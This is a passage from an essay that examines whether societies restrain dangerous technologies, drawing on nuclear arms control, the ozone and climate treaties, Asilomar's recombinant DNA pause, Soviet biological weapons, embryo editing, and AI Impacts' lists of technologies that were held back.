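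Americans express much more restraint when pollsters ask about a rule. In a survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83% said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. In the YouGov survey, 21% said the United States should never use nuclear weapons, 56% would allow it only in response to a nuclear attack, and 7% would allow it in some other circumstances. Most Americans accept a rule against striking first, but many might abandon it in a war that was going badly. The taboo may be stronger among the officials who would give the order.

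#### Near misses

Luck has also played a part in avoiding nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. In November 1979 someone at the American air defence headquarters loaded a training scenario into the live warning system, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

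Going 81 years without nuclear war proves little about how likely it is. If the chance of nuclear use is *r* in every year, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − *r*)⁸¹.

| Chance of nuclear use in a year | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 1% | 44% | 10% |
| 3% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% | 2% | 40% |

The record makes a steady risk of 5% a year hard to believe, but it isn't enough to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. The real risk has surely varied, and was much higher in October 1962 than in 1995. Americans who think a nuclear war is likely within ten years are more pessimistic than this simple model supports, unless the danger has grown considerably. Even at 1% a year, the chance of nuclear weapons being used within a decade would be about one in ten.

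### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's facilities, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and the invasion of Ukraine hindered attempts to resume them. The treaty's expiry also ended the official declarations that outsiders used to check their estimates, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

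The table's January 2026 estimates are from Kristensen and colleagues. Usable warheads are those in military stockpiles. The totals also include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Usable warheads | Total | Trend in usable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Falling slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | Rising |
| France | 290 | 370 | Stable |
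| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Rising |
| India | 190 | 190 | Rising |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Rising |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Rising |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 | Rising |

The British entry in the last column depends partly on a higher ceiling the government announced in 2021. Kristensen and Korda don't think the arsenal grew in 2025.

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Around 2,100 of them are on high alert. All nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their forces, although delays and rising costs have held back the American and Russian programmes. Most countries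 reject nuclear weapons, and a treaty banning them took effect in 2021, but none of the nine has joined it.

Most American voters wanted to keep limits on nuclear weapons. In January 2026, a month before New START expired, YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for two organisations that campaign to reduce nuclear dangers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 91% wanted a new agreement with Russia, 57% with deeper cuts and 34% with the current limits. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, and 87% of respondents thought the United States should accept, as did 85% of Trump voters.

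Poll responses are less decisive when the question doesn't mention a deal. Verasight's *Expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal faces more opposition than support* (2026), a survey from March, found that 39% opposed a larger arsenal, 28% supported one, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Even so, the expiry of New START is among the better evidence for the belief that institutions are unwilling to change. The public supported limits, extending them for a year would have had little downside, and the treaty still lapsed without a replacement.

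Worry about nuclear weapons is widespread but hasn't surged. In February 2026, 51% of American adults were highly concerned about North Korea's nuclear programme, compared with 52% in January 2019, according to *AP NORC February 2026 W2 Topline* (2026). Similar shares were highly concerned about Russia's programme (52%) and China's (49%), for which there are no earlier figures. In a Politico poll that month, reported by Polskie Radio, at least a third of people in the United States, Britain, France and Canada thought it likely that someone would use nuclear weapons in a war within five years. The protests of 1982 have had no equivalent since, so governments today face a public that is worried but not organised.

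China is the main obstacle to a successor treaty covering the three largest nuclear powers. Trump wants China included, but Beijing argues that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. That is true, although the Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and Putin said that nobody would have to comply. Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in a joint statement in Geneva in November 1985 (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). Their negotiators were already discussing which missiles to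 remove, whereas the Shenzhen leaders announced no negotiations on cutting weapons.

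## Ozone and climate: one treaty that worked quickly and one slow transition

Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear warheads dismantled so far, but millions of people and thousands of companies cause pollution. That makes pollution a harder test of the belief that people will never change. In 1987 countries signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and they have since phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that destroy it. They signed the first climate treaty in 1992, but greenhouse gas emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

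### Spray cans

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs were popular because they don't burn, poison anyone or react with much. Molina and Rowland realised that this stability was a problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

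Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, so the warning was only a prediction.

American consumers reacted to it anyway. Richard Benedick, who later led the US negotiators, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the market for spray cans fell by nearly two-thirds before the government regulated them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts the fall at more than half. In June 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon became the first state to pass a ban. The federal government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans in 1978.

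This counts against the claim that people never change their habits because of a distant danger, but the change was easy. A roll-on deodorant works about as well as a spray, and the propane and butane that replaced CFCs in spray cans were cheaper.

Consumers also could not have solved the problem by buying fewer spray cans. In the mid-1970s, spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and the United States for roughly half of the world's. Cutting American spray can sales by two-thirds would therefore have reduced American use by about a third and world use by about a sixth. A recession probably explains part of the fall in sales, so the reduction due to consumers' choices was smaller still.

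Consumers could not boycott the CFCs in an office building's air conditioning or in the solvent used to clean a circuit board. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974 but had nearly returned to its earlier peak by the mid-1980s, as manufacturers used more of them in cooling and foam. In 1985, someone could have concluded from these figures that people had made a token change and then carried on as before.

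### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The chemical industry resisted further rules. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, but argued that no such evidence existed. In 1980 producers and users formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and at about that time DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes. The science seemed to help the industry, since the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from more than 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% by 1984.

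In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. None of the models had predicted this "ozone hole", and it alarmed the public. Scientists had still not established its cause when diplomats met in Montreal two years later, and the negotiators officially left it out of their discussions.

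Industry had begun to shift its position by 1986, when the Alliance accepted the idea of international limits and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. No company had a reason to develop a more expensive refrigerant while its competitors could keep selling CFCs. Some officials in Ronald Reagan's administration still opposed a treaty. His interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead, which would have depended entirely on individuals changing their habits.

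Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The first version only halved CFC use, too little to save the ozone layer, but it let countries tighten the limits as evidence arrived. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel concluded that human-made chlorine was causing the ozone hole, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

| Agreement | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Richer countries halve their use of CFCs by 1999 |
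| London, 1990 | Richer countries end CFC use by 2000, poorer ones by 2010, with a fund to help them |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Richer countries end CFC use by 1996 and later phase out HCFCs, the first substitutes |
| Kigali, 2016 | Countries cut HFCs, the next substitutes, by about 80% by 2047 |

HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). Countries therefore used an ozone treaty to address a climate problem that the treaty's success had helped create.

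### Why countries joined and stayed

Without a world government to impose fines, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the poker-chip experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, developed this idea in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) and earlier papers. The example of the ten households around the polluted lake shows why his basic model gives pessimistic results.

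A filter costs $100 and is worth $30 to every household. If three households form a pact, each pays $100 for $90 of benefit, so the pact isn't worth having. If four do, each pays $100 for $120 of benefit and gains $20. Nobody leaves the pact of four, because the other three would then give up. But a fifth household won't join, because it would pay $100 for an extra $30 of benefit. The pact therefore stops at four members, and the lake's households gain $800 altogether instead of the $2,000 they could have had.

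In general, the pact has *k* members, where *k* is the smallest number for which *kb* is larger than *c*. In this model, nearly everyone joins a treaty only when it achieves little. If a filter cost $280, for example, all ten would have to join, but each would gain only $20.

The Montreal Protocol escaped this trap partly through trade. Members agreed not to buy CFCs, or products containing them, from countries outside the treaty, and later not to sell CFCs to them. Suppose each household on the lake does business worth $20 with each of its neighbours, and pact members stop trading with outsiders. A household that joins when *k* others are members keeps its trade with those *k* and loses its trade with the remaining 9 − *k*. If it stays out, it keeps its trade with the outsiders and loses its trade with the members. Joining therefore changes its position by

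*b* − *c* + 20(2*k* − 9) = −70 + 20(2*k* − 9).

| Other households in the pact | Gain from joining without trade rules | Gain from joining with trade rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$70 | −$250 |
| 4 | −$70 | −$90 |
| 6 | −$70 | −$10 |
| 7 | −$70 | $30 |
| 9 | −$70 | $110 |

With trade rules, a household loses by joining a small pact but gains by joining a large one, so "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are both stable. The households can move from "nobody joins" to "everybody joins" by agreeing that the pact starts only when eight have signed, because signing early then carries no risk. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol took effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

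A trade threat works only if countries outside the treaty believe it, and they may doubt it because members also lose business when they carry it out. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's threat was credible because, without it, production would have moved to those countries and hurt the members' own companies.

Poorer countries had a different objection. They had used few CFCs, wanted refrigerators, and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. At the London meeting of 1990, richer countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out of the treaty, joined in 1991 and 1992. The nine households could have offered the same deal to the tannery, whose filter cost far more than theirs.

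The United States hardly faced a collective action problem, because it stood to gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. Barrett cites an analysis in which the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost $21 billion and that the benefits to Americans would be worth about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined and about $1.4 trillion if none did. Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the exact figures depend on how one values lives in the distant future. But even a tenth of the benefit of acting alone would have been several times the cost.

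### The ozone layer today

The ozone hole still opens every year because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. Concentrations of ozone-depleting substances have been "declining slowly since about 2000", according to Steinbrecht (2026). Over Antarctica, they have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

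The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that recovery could take up to ten years longer because of space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories still use as raw materials for other products. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

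The size of the ozone hole in a single year can easily mislead people about whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). An unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica caused the 2026 hole to grow to 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles (about 10% to 19%) larger if concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

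Compliance hasn't been perfect either. In 2018 scientists reported that the concentration of one banned gas, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than it should, and others traced much of the extra gas to eastern China. Emissions there had dropped sharply by 2019, after the authorities took action against illegal producers. Atmospheric measurements now point to a similar problem with the greenhouse gas HFC-23, whose emissions are higher than countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged each other to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

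The Kigali meeting also gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, 28% less than the record $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of the $695 million was new money. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). If the payments were important in bringing countries into the treaty, the cut puts some of that cooperation at risk, although the fund had not spent all of its earlier money.

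### Kyoto and Paris

The 1992 climate treaty set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made cuts binding for industrialised countries, which had to reduce their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted them or seriously harmed the American economy. President Bill Clinton never submitted Kyoto for approval, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

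For the United States, the costs and benefits of the Kyoto Protocol looked very different from those of the ozone treaty. Using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, Sunstein put Kyoto's cost to the United States at $325 billion and its benefits to Americans at $12 billion. Critics think such models understate climate damage, especially the risk of catastrophe. But Kyoto would have done little to prevent that damage, because its targets were modest and did not cover most of the future growth in the world's emissions.

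Kyoto also lacked the features that Barrett credits for Montreal's success. It had no trade restrictions. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by leaving. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that stayed in met their targets, at least on paper. For Russia and Ukraine this took no effort, since their industries had collapsed after 1990.

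In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments took the opposite approach. Each country chooses its own pledge, reports its progress and faces no penalty for falling short. Together they aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Nearly every country joined, as one would expect from Barrett's model when a treaty requires so little.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, as Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* notes. It had also left in 2020 and rejoined the following year. It lost no trade under the agreement either time. Under a separate European Union measure, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have owed a charge since January 2026 for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge gives exporters to Europe a reason to cut emissions, or at least gives their governments a reason to tax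 carbon first and keep the revenue.

### Emissions and projected warming

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries have promised with what the Paris goals require. Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That was slightly less than in 2024, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether emissions are rising or falling. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4% and 1.1%. Emissions from land fell, partly because wildfires were less severe, and this offset the increase, so the flat total isn't good evidence that people are burning less fuel.

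The longer trend is better evidence of change. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, emissions in 2025 would have been roughly five billion tonnes higher, almost as much as the United States emits in a year. The pandemic and slower growth in China's heavy industry account for some of the difference, so not all of it is due to climate policy.

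Projections of warming by 2100 have also improved. The 2015 figure comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the 2024 and 2025 figures from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| Year of estimate | Warming under existing policies | Warming if countries meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
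| 2015 | About 4°C | |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

*By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a key role in this fall in projected warming. But forecasters in 2015 expected fossil fuels to grow faster than they have, and some of that growth might not have happened even without a treaty. Small changes from year to year are even less meaningful. For example, a new method accounts for 0.1°C of the improvement between 2024 and 2025.

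The outlook for pledges got worse in 2026. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, attributed this to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions (NDTV, *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, 2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and power companies burned more coal.

Governments have fallen far short of their stated goals. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot "has been lost". On the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and return to 1.5°C by 2100, with about even odds of success.

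| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for that path, relative to 2025 | 18% | 45% |
| Pledged | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Countries have therefore pledged between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035, and their policies don't yet deliver all of that. Even if they met all their pledges, including those that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 would be six billion tonnes too high for a path below 2°C and 16 billion too high for the path back to 1.5°C, according to UNEP's text, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

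The ozone treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. Its original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to estimates reported by IISD, an environmental research institute. That makes it one of the most effective climate policies so far, although few of its negotiators had climate in mind.

### When clean energy became cheap

In 2010 electricity from a new large solar farm cost more than 40 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. By 2024 it cost about 4 cents, less than electricity from a new coal or gas plant in most places. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by about 90% over the same period, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. UNEP says solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasters expected.

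Governments had a large part in this. The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth or more each time the total number ever made has doubled, because manufacturers learn as they produce. Somebody had to buy the expensive early panels. From 2000 German law guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, and German households paid for it through their bills. China later subsidised factories on an enormous scale. Buyers in Pakistan and Texas now benefit from money that Germans spent twenty years ago, so this was a contribution to a common good on a scale that the free-rider argument would not predict. (Many Germans complained about the bills, and the government cut the guaranteed price several times.)

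Cheap substitutes remove the free-rider problem. If a filter on the lake was worth $30 to each household and its price fell from $100 to $20, each household would gain $10 by installing one, even if no neighbour did, and nobody would need a treaty or a fine. Solar power is now cheap enough for this to happen in many countries, as propane was in spray cans.

A company that builds a solar farm doesn't have to close a coal plant. So far much of the new clean electricity has met growing demand instead of replacing fossil fuels, which is why fossil fuel emissions could rise in 2025 while solar power broke records. Clean steel, cement and long-distance flights still cost considerably more than the conventional versions.

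### Why ozone was easier

| | Ozone-depleting substances | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Fossil fuel companies, farms, factories and nearly every household |
| Substitutes | Cheap at once for spray cans, within about a decade for most other uses | Cheap for electricity and many cars, expensive for steel, cement and flying |
| Visibility of harm | Images of a hole over Antarctica, and a link to skin cancer | Heat, floods and fires that also happen without climate change |
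| Who pays | Chemical companies and their customers, with a fund for poorer countries | Fuel producers, their workers and most consumers, with much dispute over aid |

The number of producers matters less than people often assume. The research group InfluenceMap traced 80% of fossil carbon dioxide emissions between 2016 and 2022 to the products of 57 companies and state producers. Governments could regulate 57 organisations, but they can't easily shut them down, because the rest of the economy runs on their products. CFCs were a minor product even for DuPont, which could expect to profit from the substitutes. A coal company has little else to sell, so it has the same reason to fight as the tannery on the lake.

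Visibility is also harder to judge than it looks in the table. Nobody can see the ozone hole, and almost nobody lives under it, but coloured satellite maps made it look like a hole in the sky, and people already feared cancer. Climate change now causes much more visible harm than ozone loss ever did, yet emissions are still near their record. Visible harm may help start a negotiation, but the cost of substitutes and the question of who pays seem to explain more of the difference in results.

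### Unwilling people or slow institutions

Climate change provides good evidence for the habits version of the claim that people will not change. Scientists have warned the public about warming since at least 1988, and people in rich countries have gone on flying, eating beef and buying bigger cars. In the climate surveys of 2008 to 2018, about one in five Americans said they expected failure because people were unwilling to change. Most people who told interviewers they would give 1% of their income have never had to pay it.

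Voters sometimes reject laws too, so slow institutions are not always holding back a willing public. The French government abandoned a fuel tax increase in December 2018 after weeks of "yellow vest" protests. Australians elected a government that had promised to repeal the country's carbon tax, and it did so in 2014. In such cases institutions were slow because people were unwilling to pay. But opposition to carbon pricing isn't a fixed feature of human nature. In November 2024, about 62% of voters in Washington state chose to keep a carbon market that opponents said was raising petrol prices.

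The differences between countries fit the institutional explanation better. Britain's emissions within its own borders roughly halved between 1990 and 2024, largely because power companies replaced coal with gas and wind. The last coal power station closed in September 2024, and household electricity worked as before. Britain's contribution to global emissions fell by less because some factories had moved abroad. In 2025, emissions fell in the European Union and rose in the United States. If human nature were the main obstacle, rich countries with similar people should have had more similar results.

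The ozone case supports the same conclusion. Americans bought fewer spray cans within three years of the first warning, but world CFC production recovered. It fell to almost nothing only after governments had set limits, companies had developed substitutes and richer countries had agreed to help pay for the change. Most refrigerator owners today do not know what replaced CFCs.

Slow institutions can still do harm, because a country that acts too late misses its deadline. At current rates, every five years of carbon dioxide emissions add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to the Mail & Guardian. Avoiding five years of those emissions would lower the peak by about as much, however late it happened, which counts against the belief that change is impossible. The world will very likely miss the 45% cut by 2035, but a prediction that emissions will be no lower in 2035 than in 2025 is much less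 likely to be right.

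## Dangerous biology, and how far the successes generalise

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain genetic experiments, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. No law required it, and the experiments hadn't harmed anyone. Gene splicing had not yet produced anything to sell, whereas CFC makers and coal companies had large businesses to defend by the time governments tried to limit them.

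### A pause of seven months

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, made some of the first in the early 1970s by combining bacterial genes with a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories often use and that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be sure his staff were safe, so he paused the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

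In 1973 Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and others gave *E. coli* new genes that made it resistant to an antibiotic. Scientists who heard about this at a conference appealed to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for help. He and ten others, including Boyer and Cohen, then published the letter asking for a pause until an international meeting could assess the danger.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The participants had almost no data on the risks, so they agreed to match precautions to their best guesses of the danger and to be stricter at the start. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks and showers. They trusted biological barriers even more, meaning bacteria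 too feeble to survive outside a laboratory. They also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed rules in July 1976. Some experiments had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. The rules applied only to scientists with NIH funding, but nearly everyone in the field had it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH cut some of his funding.

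Revised rules in January 1979 eased containment for K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, according to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli* (Fredrickson directed the NIH). About 80% of studies used that strain (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and in July 1981 the NIH's advisers voted to exempt it.

Three decades after the pause, Berg wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The pause therefore probably didn't prevent a disaster. But the scientists couldn't know that in 1974, and they held back, contrary to the unwillingness belief. Their sacrifice was small, since the pause delayed only part of a new field by about seven months. They also had a selfish reason, because they preferred writing the rules themselves to leaving them to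 Congress.

### Who was left out

About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists came to Asilomar. Berg thinks the meeting won the public's trust because scientists had raised the alarm themselves and let reporters watch them argue. But ordinary citizens had no say. The organisers also kept biological warfare, gene therapy and genetically modified food off the agenda. Berg defends this choice, arguing that the safety of experiments already planned was more urgent.

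He says the scientists came from throughout the world. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) instead reports 140 from the United States and Britain. It summarises an editorial in which Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take global public concerns seriously.

Some of the people who had been excluded later got a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to review them. The panel let the work go ahead with extra precautions, which the city made law in 1977. From 1978, the NIH's advisory committee had to include members of the public. Even so, Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protects scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually breeds distrust.

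Berg doubted that the model would work again, because later disputes involve more money and deeper religious and ethical conflicts. Connecticut Public (2025) reported similar doubts from a veteran of the 1975 meeting, who noted that the tools for altering genes are now cheap and widespread. Yet biologists have recently tried something similar. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of natural ones, so the bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards such organisms and stopped. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, so they gave up research rather than a product, as in 1974.

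### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries. But the treaty had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

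The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that served as a cover for weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production.

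In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause years later. Western governments had suspected a weapons programme but learned much more about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected in October 1989. In September 1992 Russia's deputy foreign minister said that banned activities had continued "from 1946 until March 1992", as reported in The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Russia then agreed to let American inspectors into its laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992).

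The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for the belief that institutions are unwilling to change. The Soviet government promised to give up these weapons, faced little risk of exposure, and expanded its work on them. Nobody has fully explained why, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, even a 900-page study could not establish whom the Soviets meant to attack. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001 and the Biological Weapons Convention still has none.

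The American decision to give up biological weapons is evidence that people can change their behaviour, although it took less self-denial than it might seem. The United States had nuclear weapons, and its officials doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and pursued biological ones for another twenty years, so giving them up was not an obvious choice for a nuclear power.

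### He Jiankui and edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the person who develops from it can pass the change on. In 2015 scientists at an international summit said that using the technique would be irresponsible until the safety problems were resolved and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

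He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls faced the risk of unintended changes for little benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019.

Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries, 75 of which banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. None explicitly allowed it.

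This restraint came under more pressure in 2025. In May, three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. By the end of the year, at least two American start-ups were working towards editing embryos. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the method to be safe. Since 2015, Congress has used spending laws to stop the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such attempts. By the start of 2026, nobody had confirmed another birth from an edited embryo, but a national ban can't stop a company from opening a clinic in a more permissive country.

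Scientists do not always do whatever is possible. Thousands of laboratories can edit genes, but only one team is known to have produced edited children. However, demand has been low, because most couples who carry a disease gene can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Restraint would be harder to maintain if there were a cheap and reliable way to make children healthier or cleverer.

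### Lists of technologies that people held back

Recombinant DNA is a famous case that people usually cite because it went well. Two researchers interested in whether anyone could slow AI have looked for less famous cases, using different rules for what counts as one.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the more selective list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She looked for technologies that she guessed were valuable, but whose progress or use seemed drastically slower than it could be because of safety or ethical concerns. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and recombinant DNA. She concludes that deliberately slowing a technology is common.

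Her rule doesn't require the caution to be wise. Her first example is an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines. It lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year. Anyone who counts the ban as a success for restraint has to accept that restraint can lead to deaths.

Her colleagues later adopted a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed eleven plausible cases that the group hadn't investigated and three that it had: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

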